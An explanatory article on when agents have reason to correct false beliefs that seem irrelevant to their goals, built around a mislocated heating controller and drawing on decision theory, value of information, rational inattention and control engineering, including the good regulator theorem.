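# Whether and when agents should correct false beliefs irrelevant to their goals

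## When is a false belief irrelevant to an agent's goals?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that uses beliefs about the world to choose actions in pursuit of goals, including people, animals, firms and perhaps some machines. All but the simplest agents have false beliefs, and many of these don't affect what the agent is trying to do. A surgeon can be wrong about the capital of Australia without harming a patient. Philosophers, decision theorists, control engineers and AI researchers have all encountered versions of the question of whether such an agent has any reason to correct the error, either by making the belief more accurate or by giving it up. The answer depends partly on how much of the world the agent's goals concern. An agent that wants only to keep one quantity steady can be wrong about nearly everything else, but any false belief about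 its surroundings seems to matter to an agent that wants an accurate picture of them.

A heating controller in a Helsinki house has the goal of keeping the living room at 20 degrees. Because of a mistake during installation, its memory lists the house's location as Lisbon. This does no harm in the first winter, because the controller switches the boiler on when a wall thermometer falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21, and would do the same in any city. In the second winter, the owner turns on a preheating function that should have the room warm by seven in the morning after a cool night. The controller now uses the forecast for its stored location to decide how early to start the boiler. One January night, the forecast for Lisbon is 11 degrees, so the controller starts the boiler at half past six. But it is minus 12 outside the house and the boiler needed three hours, so the family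 comes down to a room at 15 degrees.

The controller's belief about the house's location was false in both winters, but the controller acted on it only in the second. A fact is decision-relevant for an agent when learning it could change which action is best for the agent's goals. The house's true location became decision-relevant when the owner switched preheating on. The expected gain from learning a fact before choosing, rather than after, is called the value of information. The size of the error also matters, because if the memory had held Espoo, the next city along the coast, the forecast would have been close enough that nobody would have noticed.

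### Beliefs, goals and world models

Decision theorists treat belief as a matter of degree. A more elaborate controller might give Lisbon a probability of 95 per cent, spread the rest over other cities and act on the mixture. On this view, a false belief is high confidence in something untrue, which has different practical effects from having no belief on the matter. The preheating function ran with Lisbon in the location field, but it would have stopped and asked the owner for a city if the field had been empty.

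A false belief is an error in the agent, but an unmet goal calls for a change in the world. In a room at 17 degrees, a temperature controller that believes the room is at 20 has a false belief, while one whose goal is 20 degrees has to warm the room.

An agent's world model represents the state of its surroundings and how they respond to its actions. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of an AI textbook, describes the extreme case of a model so good that the agent can ignore its senses and decide by prediction alone. A robot that navigates this way estimates its position by adding up its own movements, but wheel slip and small measurement errors accumulate until the estimate is useless. The controller in its first winter was near the opposite extreme, since it had hardly any model and relied constantly on the thermometer. Preheating lies in between. The controller has to predict how fast the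 room will warm, which requires some representation of the boiler, the walls and the weather.

No agent can make its model complete. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, points out that such an agent's model must fit inside the environment it models. The model therefore has to omit or simplify things, and simplifications are usually false in some respect.

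The best-known image of what beliefs are for comes from Frank Ramsey's *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), which describes a belief of the basic sort as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". Ramsey was discussing general laws such as "all men are mortal". He argued that we can add any amount of detail to a map, but that nobody can take in or steer by one that claims to extend to infinity, and the journey ends before the traveller needs its remoter parts. He also remarked that what we do on any occasion depends only on our beliefs, or degrees of belief, about particular matters. The image supports disregarding mistakes in the remote parts of the map only if the traveller knows the route in advance, and Ramsey himself did not conclude that such mistakes don't matter. What is relevant can change, as it did for the controller, whose goals did not depend on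 the Lisbon entry one winter but did the next.

Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, compares beliefs to maps, using the example of the Melways, a thick street directory that most drivers in Melbourne once kept in their cars. It served drivers well but would have served hikers badly, since it showed walking trails incompletely and had almost no usable information about terrain. He argues that which map one ought to steer by depends on one's interests. He reserves the word "belief" for what a person takes as given in deliberation, which he distinguishes from high confidence. Suppose two baseball fans can each choose between a bet that pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year's World Series and one that pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004 and picks the second bet at once. Mack is only almost sure, so he weighs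 the probabilities, then picks the same bet. Their reasoning differs, but if both had been wrong about 2004, the error would have led them to the same choice. High confidence is therefore enough for assessing the consequences of an error.

### Whether a thermostat believes anything

John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine such as a thermostat. McCarthy considered this legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat turns the heat on a degree below the set temperature and off a degree above. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He said it has "no opinion" about the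 weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he argued for doing so partly to provoke. Ascribing beliefs is more useful with more complex machines. If a shared computer won't run someone's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes that the user has used up his quota or that he doesn't want to run anything, and can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the code. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, McCarthy similarly asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, not a mistaken belief in either thermostat.

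In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) denied that thermostats have beliefs. He said that people speak of thermostats perceiving changes in temperature because tools extend human purposes, and that such talk is metaphor. Real beliefs, he held, have content and conditions under which they are satisfied, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. He did not consider thermostats candidates for such beliefs. He added that anyone who grants beliefs to thermostats must also grant them to telephones and adding machines, and that a science of the mind that finds minds everywhere cannot explain how minds differ from livers. Searle acknowledged that he offered no argument for his central claim that thermostats have no beliefs. He took it as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins.

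McCarthy's own criteria partly answer the worry that minds would be everywhere. Among equally good explanations of a system's behaviour, he preferred the one that ascribes the fewest beliefs, so a stone gets none. He also saw no need to say that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence expressing its belief belongs to the observer's language. Searle attacked a stronger position, that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the sense that people do. Even so, McCarthy's weaker position does not show that a thermostat with a false belief is irrational, as a person who ignores evidence is, rather than just in need of repair. Readers who side with Searle can take the controller's "belief" as shorthand for a stored value that its program uses, and ask whether the designer or owner should correct it. The choice between these views does not affect whether storing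 the wrong city leaves the family cold.

McCarthy's preference for ascribing few beliefs also limits which systems can have harmless false ones. Take a bare mechanical thermostat on a wall in Helsinki. Supposing that it falsely believes itself to be in Lisbon would explain nothing it does, so by his criterion it has no such belief. The beliefs it can have all bear directly on the furnace, and an error in one of them will usually do some harm. The electronic controller, by contrast, has a memory entry for the city, which its display shows on request and other functions can consult, even in a winter when the heating does not depend on it. An agent can have idle false beliefs only if its world model contains more than its goals currently use. People have such models, and McCarthy expected generally intelligent programs to have them too, since their programmers would have to build in a general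 view of the world, and any single task draws on only a small part of that view.

### What an error can be irrelevant to

Someone who calls the Lisbon entry irrelevant may mean only that it does not affect the present decision. Suppose the room has dropped to 18.9 degrees at nine in the evening, and the controller must choose whether to switch the boiler on or leave it off. Switching it on is right whatever city the controller is in, so the entry makes no difference. Such a claim is fairly easy to check because the options are known, but it applies only to that decision.

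A much stronger claim is that the error will never affect any decision the controller faces while it is in service. This holds only if the owner never turns on preheating and no other function uses the location. An automatic clock would break the second condition, since Helsinki is two hours ahead of Lisbon. Nobody can establish the claim by inspecting the current controller, because it is a prediction about the house, the owner and future software, and the controller could be wrong about those too. McCarthy's overheated house shows how easily such a prediction fails. His system normally had no use for information about whether its valves moved on command, but when one stuck, that information mattered most. He concluded that a better system would know a lot more about the thermal state of the house and about its own state of health.

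A still stronger claim is that the error would not matter for any goal the agent might come to have. The Lisbon entry fails this test because the owner might ask the controller to cut the heating bill, and energy prices differ between Finland and Portugal. It is hard to think of a belief that would pass, and Weatherson gives a reason to doubt that any would. On his account, a person believes something only if there is some possible decision problem, however unlikely, in which that person is disposed to take it as given. A belief that could not enter into any choice under any goal would therefore hardly count as a belief. But the possible decision problems include one in which a stranger at the door offers money for the right answer. If every goal an agent could conceivably have counts equally, nearly every error is relevant, and the term no longer separates some errors from others. A usable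 version of the test has to be limited to goals the agent has a real chance of acquiring.

An error that is irrelevant to every goal the agent might have is irrelevant to all its future decisions, and therefore to the present one. The reverse does not hold, as the controller's second winter showed. People who say that an error makes no difference have usually considered only the present decision, or the few decisions they expect. An error that will never matter also differs from one that the agent has good reason to expect will never matter. The agent can act only on its expectations, which come from the same world model that contains the error.

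### Ways of leaving an error in place

The controller can leave Lisbon in its memory by never looking for evidence. It could compare the entry with the location of its internet connection, or ask the owner to confirm it. In the first winter it has no reason to do either, because checking would use a little power and bother the owner slightly, and no answer could change when the boiler runs.

Suppose the controller now has an outdoor sensor whose readings it logs but does not use. By the end of January the log contains minus 12, minus 15 and minus 9, which are too cold for Lisbon, yet the controller is still 95 per cent confident that it is in Lisbon. It is ignoring evidence it already has in memory. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly's rough account of epistemic rationality, or rationality in belief, which one displays by believing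 what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. The controller with the log fails by this standard, which does not refer to what a belief is for, while a controller that never had a sensor does not fail.

Suppose next that the controller does run the comparison. It records in its diagnostic file that the house cannot be in Lisbon but leaves the location entry unchanged, so every function that looks up the city still gets Lisbon. The controller is keeping a belief that it recognises as false, which is a stranger failure than the others. This requires an agent with beliefs about its own beliefs, which McCarthy thought rare among the machines of his day. If belief is confidence, it also looks incoherent, because nobody can consistently be confident both that the house is in Lisbon and that it is not. The case makes sense only if one part of the agent registers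 the truth while another still acts on the false belief.

Weatherson describes a similar character, Stubbie, who uses the same maps and models for every task. He uses a street directory on hiking trails and a simple supply-and-demand diagram to forecast a whole economy, although he knows there are excellent reasons to be more flexible. Weatherson concludes that Stubbie really does believe what his maps represent and is irrationally stubborn. The parallel is imperfect because a street directory can be unsuitable for hiking without containing any false statements, whereas Lisbon is the wrong city.

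A judgment about one of these failures may not apply to the others. In the first winter, the reason for not looking is that looking takes resources and gains nothing. That reason doesn't apply to the controller with the sensor log, which already has the readings. It would only have to spend computing time to draw the conclusion, which is a different and much smaller burden. Philosophers disagree about whether it does anything wrong by not drawing the conclusion in a winter when no action depends on it. The controller that has already drawn the conclusion doesn't even need that computing time, since it only has to overwrite one entry.

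In the second winter the verdicts can be reversed. A controller without an outdoor sensor fully meets Kelly's standard, because its only evidence is the city the installer chose from the menu, and it believes only what that evidence supports. It still ought to have asked the owner to confirm the city before it began to preheat, because a wrong city could mean a cold house every morning. After a few mornings at 15 degrees, its own thermometer gives it evidence that something is wrong, and a controller that carries on as before is then ignoring evidence as well. Keeping a known error can even be defensible. If changing the location forces a restart that would stop the boiler for an hour at midnight in January, the controller does better to leave the entry alone until morning, but this doesn't justify using Lisbon's forecast in the meantime.

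## What is it worth to an agent to correct a false belief?

The family had a cold breakfast because the controller's memory held the wrong city. Decision theorists measure such harm by giving each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the better the outcome serves the agent's goals. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will have, so it compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Every utility in the example below is a cost, so the best action has the lowest expected cost.

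Each evening in October, the Helsinki controller chooses between preheating the house and waiting until the family gets up. If it preheats, it loses 2 whatever the weather. If it waits, it loses nothing on a mild night but 10 on a cold one, and three October nights in ten are cold. A controller that knows these figures but not tonight's weather expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by waiting, so it preheats and loses 2.

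If the controller gets a perfect forecast before it chooses, it preheats on the three cold nights in ten and waits on the others, so its expected cost falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 a night. The forecast therefore saves 1.4 a night compared with choosing without it. This saving is the value of information, and it is the most the controller should pay for the forecast.

The whole gain comes from the mild nights, when the forecast leads the controller to wait instead of preheating. Suppose that waiting costs 3 even on a mild night, because there is a new baby in the house. Preheating is then the better choice in any weather. A controller with the forecast still learns whether the night will be cold, but it preheats either way, so the forecast is worth nothing. For the same reason, a false belief that tonight will be mild would do no harm.

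### Good's theorem

The forecast did no harm in either version of the problem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind: for an agent that maximises expected utility, deciding after learning something for free never has a lower expected utility than deciding at once. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which depends on the order of two operations. Write P(e) for the probability that an enquiry has the result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a once the agent knows that result. The best that the agent can expect is then:

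Deciding now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Deciding after learning: Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

An agent that decides now picks the one action that does best on average across the possible results, while an agent that learns the result first can pick the best action for whichever result occurs. Learning first can't lower the agent's average, because it could still take the action it would have taken anyway. The gain is zero exactly when the same action is best, or tied for best, under every result that has some chance of occurring. This gives a precise test of whether a fact is relevant to a decision.

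Evidence can change an agent's beliefs without changing its decision, and it is then worth nothing to the agent. Suppose the forecast is right only 60 per cent of the time. When it predicts a mild night, the chance of cold falls from 30 to 22 per cent, but waiting still has an expected cost of 2.2, compared with 2 for preheating, so the controller preheats whatever the forecast. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, the controller preheats when the forecast is cold and waits when it is mild. Its expected cost is then 1.36, so the forecast is worth 0.64.

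Ramsey worked out a version of the result before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). As Skyrms recounts, Ramsey's agent sets continuous quantities instead of choosing from a short list, and the best settings depend on whether some unknown proposition is true. For this agent, any evidence that bears on the proposition has positive value, because even a slight change in its probability slightly changes the best setting. A controller that could choose how many minutes to preheat would therefore have some use for the 60 per cent forecast. More false beliefs are harmless to an agent with few options than to one that can fine-tune what it does.

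Ramsey also considered evidence that shifts a probability without settling the question. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's proof to agents that never become certain of anything they observe, such as someone who glimpses a thermometer in bad light.

The proof requires that the enquiry is free, that it doesn't alter the situation or the available actions, and that the agent is sure it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Even then, the guarantee covers only expected utility, calculated from the agent's own probabilities. For example, a forecast that is 80 per cent accurate sometimes predicts a mild night before a cold one. A controller that relies on it then loses 10, whereas one without the forecast would have preheated and lost 2.

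### Which facts can have value

Calculating the value of information takes probabilities and utilities, which a designer may not have. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a rougher test that requires only knowledge of what affects what. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows without loops whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its utility. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and an arrow into the decision marks something that the agent observes before it chooses. The preheating problem, with one extra fact added, looks like this:

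City → Tonight's weather → Cost ← Preheating decision

City → Telephone dialling code

To test whether a fact is worth knowing, the designer draws an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent could observe it, and checks every path between the fact and the utility. A known fact blocks a path if it is in the middle of a causal chain or is the common cause of what is on either side of it. The decision counts as known. Where two arrows on a path point into the same variable, that variable blocks the path unless the agent knows it or something it affects. If every path is blocked, the fact is worth nothing to an agent that already has its other observations.

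Tonight's weather passes the test because an arrow runs directly from it to the cost. The city also passes if the controller can't observe the weather, because the path from city to weather to cost is open. If the controller has a perfect forecast, it knows the weather, and that blocks the path. Knowing the city then adds nothing, so the controller has no reason to correct the Lisbon entry for this decision. A fallible forecast leaves the path open, and knowing how often nights are cold in its city helps the controller judge whether to trust the forecast. The dialling code affects neither the weather nor the cost, but it is a useful clue to the city if the controller knows neither the city nor the weather.

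Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university system that predicts the grades of new students. In their diagram, a student's race affects which high school they attend, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their grade. Gender affects none of these. A system that observes the school gains nothing from also learning a student's race or gender. If the designers hide the school from the system, learning the student's race becomes valuable because it helps predict the grade. Whether an error about one fact matters can therefore depend on which other facts the agent knows.

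The researchers proved the test correct for problems with a single decision. The fact has no value under any probabilities and utilities if all the paths are blocked, and it has value under some, but not necessarily all, if a path is open. For example, the diagram is the same whether waiting on a mild night costs 0 or 3, yet the forecast is worth 1.4 in one case and nothing in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of incentives and requires its user to know the causal relationships.

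This requirement is serious when the agent itself applies the test. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), treats an agent as having an incentive to observe a fact if that fact has positive value of information. But a controller whose world model has no arrow from city to weather will conclude that observing the city is worthless to it, even if it applies the test correctly.

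### How a false belief can hide its own relevance

An agent estimates the value of information from its current beliefs, some of which may be false. Suppose the controller in the Helsinki house can buy a perfect local forecast for 0.5 a night. If it is certain that it is in Lisbon, it puts the chance of a cold October night at 0.01. It expects to lose 0.1 a night by waiting, or 0.02 with the forecast, before the fee. It therefore values the forecast at 0.08, doesn't buy it and waits every night. The true chance of cold is 0.3, so it loses 3 a night on average. With the forecast, it would have lost an average of 0.6 plus the 0.5 fee, or 1.1.

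Other estimates of the chance of cold have different effects:

| Estimated chance of cold | Choice without the forecast | Value it puts on the forecast | Buys at 0.5? | True average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Wait | 0.08 | No | 3 |
| 0.1 | Wait | 0.8 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 0.3 (correct) | Preheat | 1.4 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | Preheat | 1.0 | Yes | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | Preheat | 0.2 | No | 2 |

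A moderate error does no harm here, because a controller that puts the chance at 0.1 or 0.5 still buys the forecast and makes the same choices as an accurate one. After a month, it can use its record of real nights to correct its estimate. Only the extreme errors stop the controller from buying the forecast that would reveal them.

The controller with the estimate of 0.01 can learn from cold mornings, but the one with 0.9 never has any. It preheats every night, so the room is always warm by seven, and without an outdoor sensor it never finds out how often it could have waited. It could experiment by waiting for a night, but it expects this to cost 9 instead of 2. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a paper in economic theory, notes that agents may end up with false beliefs while choosing optimally if experiments are expensive. The paper is mainly about a deeper problem, which is that an agent's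 beliefs can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting, when the truth is not among the possibilities in its model.

Even slight doubt about a belief can make it worth checking. Suppose a controller gives Lisbon a probability of 95 per cent and Helsinki 5 per cent, and can ask the owner which is right. If the answer is Helsinki, the controller will start buying the forecast and save 1.9 a night. With a 5 per cent chance of that answer, asking is worth about 0.1 for a single night, which might not justify disturbing the owner. But the answer stays useful, and over the 31 nights of October the expected saving comes to almost 3, leaving aside anything the controller would learn from cold mornings. Whether the question is worth asking therefore depends on whether the controller considers one decision or all those it expects to face. A controller that is certain of Lisbon values asking at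 zero over any period.

### The cost of attention

Even free information takes effort to process. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modelled this by supposing that an agent's observations can affect its actions only through a channel of finite capacity, measured as in communications engineering. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the large economics literature that has since developed from this idea. In the review's basic model, an agent chooses what to find out and how precisely, receives a signal and then acts. It maximises expected utility minus a penalty for information, which is usually a constant multiplied by the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty.

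An agent of this kind never spends effort distinguishing between two signals that would lead it to the same action. If minus 12 and minus 15 degrees both call for preheating, the controller should register only that the night is cold. If information takes enough effort to get, or the agent is confident enough beforehand, it does best to learn nothing and always take the same action. This agrees with the advice of philosophers who warn against cluttering the mind with trivia.

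How soon an agent stops gathering information as the price rises depends on its prior belief. Economists measure information in bits, where one bit is the amount that settles a fair coin toss. Under Maćkowiak and colleagues' conditions for an optimum, a controller that correctly puts the chance of cold at 0.3 gathers at least some information about the weather until the price reaches about 6 per bit. A controller that mistakenly puts the chance at 0.01 stops at about 1.3. At any price in between, only the accurate controller looks at the weather.

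Rational inattention can make it seem sensible to leave an error uncorrected, but only if the agent is right about what deserves its attention. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) drops this assumption. In its model, a farmer sets many inputs, and attending to each one has a small cost. He sets the inputs he ignores at random and does not remember what he did. If he starts out thinking that an important input is unlikely to matter, he ignores it, fails to notice the evidence in his own harvests and goes on ignoring it. Even a tiny cost of attention can then lead to an arbitrarily large loss, whereas the cost would limit the loss if he knew what was worth attending to.

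The researchers tested the model with seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, who tie pieces of raw seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water. The farmers had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. Yet 86 per cent of the 489 surveyed could not say how large their pods were, though almost all knew the distance between their lines. The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. Farmers did attend to the spacing between pods, and most already used the better of the two distances tested. But the median farmer stood to gain about 7 per cent in income by using the best of the pod sizes he already planted, and about 38 per cent by using the best size in trials of a wider range. These figures are projections from trial yields and assume that prices and other methods stay the same.

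The farmers helped with the trials or watched them, and had access to all the raw data, but their pod sizes did not change significantly afterwards. They responded only after the researchers gave each farmer a table of his own results by pod size. Average pod size in the trial group then rose by about 7 grams relative to the control group; the average at the start of the study was about 106 grams. This estimate is statistically weak, though the contrast with the farmers' behaviour before they saw the tables is firmer. Most of these farmers had no opinion about the best pod size. A mistaken belief that size was not worth tracking seems to have held them back.

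Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, ask which errors of this kind will last. One of their examples is a patient who takes a worthless cold medicine. She is sure that she recovers slowly without it, so she times her recovery only when she takes it and never gets the comparison that would prove her wrong. A man who believes in a miracle cure for baldness, however, will eventually discover his error, because he has to notice what he buys anyway, and he is still buying the cure instead of shampoo. The researchers also find that large errors can last longer than small ones, because someone who badly underestimates a factor seldom has reason to measure it, as with the controller that put the chance of cold at 0.01 instead of 0.1. They assume that agents give the truth zero probability, and acknowledge that in their model giving it even a tiny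 probability would eventually reveal the error.

### When learning does harm

So far, learning has at worst wasted resources. It can do more damage when one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem fails. One such assumption is that an enquiry leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

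Finding out a fact can also spoil an experience. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first finds out who the villain is, even for free, she will enjoy the novel less and choose the biography, so she is better off not knowing. The forum post *In Defence of False Beliefs* argues that, for most people, it makes almost no practical difference whether they think that gravity works as Einstein described or just that heavy things fall down. But even a belief that affects no decision can be comforting, and a witness to a murder can be in danger merely for knowing about it. In such cases ignorance serves the agent's goals, so the value of a fact depends on more than the choices it would improve.

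Predictors can also give an agent a reason to turn down free information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that it takes the action. An agent that follows this theory will turn down a free look inside the opaque box. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking would be a sign that the box is empty. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds for causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they bring about.

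Schwarz thinks that it can fail there too. In one of his cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone would choose without any evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. Her predictions are reliable. A bystander then offers a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability. Someone who ignores the note can expect a dollar, while someone who reads it will follow it and can expect 90 cents. The case depends on a predictor who has rewarded uninformed choice, and a heating controller that uses weather forecasts faces no such predictor. The case is therefore a good reason to doubt that the theorem is a law of rationality, but hardly a reason for the controller to avoid forecasts.

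Agents who respond to one's beliefs are much more common than perfect predictors. Suppose two firms are considering a market with room for only one. A firm that enters alone earns 5, each loses 2 if both enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. The managers of one firm falsely believe that they would profit even with a competitor, so they will enter no matter what. The other firm knows this and stays out, so the managers' firm earns 5. If the managers learn the truth, and the other firm knows that they have, it can commit to entering first, and their firm will stay out and earn nothing. Their false belief was valuable only because the other firm knew about it and stayed out in response.

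*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when agents with mistaken models can displace accurate ones in a population that plays such games. In some environments the same commitment is beneficial in every game, so agents can benefit from a single false belief that they never revise. In others, the beneficial commitment differs from game to game. Agents that fit a mistaken model to the data can then do better than agents with a fixed belief, because they arrive at different false beliefs in different games. A fixed false belief may also harm the agents who hold it while it is rare but help them once it is common.

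An agent may also have reason to distrust its own reaction to evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner about to receive a brain implant that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also discusses Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, and so arranged both to block out the song and to make himself unable to act on it. Good's theorem requires that an agent trust its future opinions: supposing it will later give a claim a probability of 0.1, it should give the claim that probability now. Ulysses could not meet this condition because he expected to stop believing in a danger that he had good reason to think was real.

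More ordinary agents fail in the same way. Suppose the owner moves the controller to a town where only one October night in ten is cold. Waiting there costs an average of 1 a night and preheating costs 2, so the controller is right to wait. But if its software treats a single cold night as proof that every night will be cold, it will preheat for the rest of the month after the first frost, at twice the average cost of waiting. Until someone repairs the software, the owner would save money by disconnecting the outdoor sensor.

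## How much must an agent know to regulate a single variable?

A controller that preheats has to predict the weather, so a false belief about the weather can mislead it. But many regulators, which are systems that keep a variable near a target despite disturbances, don't predict anything. Engineers could build a regulator for the Helsinki living room in several ways, and the same false belief can ruin one design without affecting another.

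A heated room loses heat faster the colder it is outside. If T is the room temperature and O the outside temperature, the loss is k(T − O), where k depends on the walls and windows. Suppose k is 0.2 kilowatts per degree. When the boiler supplies u kilowatts, the room warms or cools until supply equals loss:

u = k(T − O), so T = O + u/k

At 0 degrees outside, for example, the room needs 4 kilowatts to stay at the target of 20.

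### Three controllers

A forecast controller has no indoor thermometer. It starts from the outside temperature it believes in, B, and supplies the heat that would be right if B were true, u = k(20 − B). Substituting this into the equation above gives:

T = 20 + (O − B)

Each degree of error in the controller's belief about the outside temperature puts the room one degree further from its target. If the controller believes it is 5 degrees outside when it is 0, the room settles at 15. If it relied on the Lisbon forecast of 11 degrees on a night when it was minus 12, the room would settle at minus 3.

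This controller also needs the right value of k. If its value is 10 per cent too low, the room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, even with a perfect forecast. Two false beliefs can cancel out, so correcting only one can make an agent do worse. A controller that believes it is minus 5 outside when it is 0, and that k is 0.16 when it is 0.2, supplies exactly 4 kilowatts and keeps the room at 20. If someone corrects only the outside temperature, the room drops to 16.

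A proportional controller measures the room and heats it in proportion to the present error, u = g(20 − T), where g is the heat it supplies per degree of error. Setting supply equal to loss gives:

g(20 − T) = k(T − O), so 20 − T = k(20 − O)/(g + k)

With g at 1.8 kilowatts per degree, the room settles 2 degrees too cold when it is 0 outside and 3 degrees too cold when it is minus 10. The boiler runs only while there is an error, so some error has to remain to keep it running. A larger g shrinks the error but never removes it, and if the thermometer responds slowly, a very large g makes the temperature swing up and down.

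The designer could combine the two rules as u = k(20 − B) + g(20 − T). The room then settles k(B − O)/(g + k) below the target. If g = 9k, a forecast that is 5 degrees too warm leaves the room half a degree too cold. Feedback from the thermometer removes nine tenths of the temperature error that the false belief would otherwise cause, without changing the belief.

An integral controller accumulates past errors. As long as the room is too cold it keeps raising the heat, and as long as the room is too warm it keeps lowering it:

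rate of change of u = c(20 − T)

The heat can stop changing only when T is exactly 20. This condition doesn't depend on O or k, so the controller reaches the target under any constant outside temperature the boiler can handle. The room may overshoot, but in this simple model the swings always die out. Engineers usually add a proportional term to damp them.

Suppose the integral controller's memory also contains an entry for the outside temperature, which is wrong: 5 degrees instead of 0. If the program never reads the entry, the error has no effect. If the program uses the entry to set the boiler's initial output, the boiler starts at 3 kilowatts and the room is too cold for a while, but the accumulated correction grows to 1 kilowatt and cancels the error. Correcting the entry would make the room more comfortable for the first few hours and change nothing after that.

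The table gives the temperature at which the room settles when it is 0 degrees outside.

| The controller's error | Forecast | Proportional | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Believes it is 5 degrees outside | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Puts k 10 per cent too low | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Thermometer reads 2 degrees too high | 20 | 16.2 | 18 |

The last row shows that the integral controller depends on an accurate thermometer. The controller can tolerate errors about the weather and the walls, but any error in the thermometer reading produces an equally large error in the room temperature for as long as the reading is wrong. An agent with a narrow goal still needs a few accurate beliefs, and its design determines which ones.

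### The good regulator theorem

The integral controller looks like a counterexample to a famous claim in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that regulation requires making a model, which earlier writers had treated as one option among many. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

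In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system's state S varies at random, and the regulator takes an action R, which may depend on S. Together S and R determine an outcome Z. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) illustrates the proof with a numerical example that is easy to adapt to a house. Suppose days are mild, cold or freezing with equal probability, and the house is comfortable if the boiler is set to low on mild days, medium on cold days and high on freezing days. A regulator that always matches the setting to the day gets the same outcome every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. A second regulator does the same on cold and freezing days, but on mild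 days it tosses a coin to choose between low and medium, and medium makes the house stuffy. The house is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and stuffy with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits.

The general argument follows the same lines. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already the more common overall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never randomises between actions with different outcomes. It might still toss a coin between two settings that are equally comfortable, but Conant and Ashby regarded this as needless complexity. Once they had removed it, each state led to exactly one action. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from system states to actions:

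R = h(S)

In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping. A card on the boiler listing a setting for each of three kinds of day would qualify. The mapping also doesn't limit what the regulator believes. Suppose its weather sensor reports mild days as freezing and freezing days as mild, and its program swaps the settings for those days. The regulator is then wrong about the weather on two of the three kinds of day, but it always chooses the right setting.

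Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original title and summary extremely misleading, because people who make a model usually try to reconstruct the variables and structure of a system. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a device that copies its input to its output is a model of whatever produced the input. Harwood adds that the best action may be the same in every state, in which case the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the system. A cellar that stays at the right temperature all year without heating is an example. Both writers also note that the proof assumes the regulator knows S perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to imperfect knowledge, and Wentworth's repaired version yields a more substantial model when a regulator must be ready for many different tasks.

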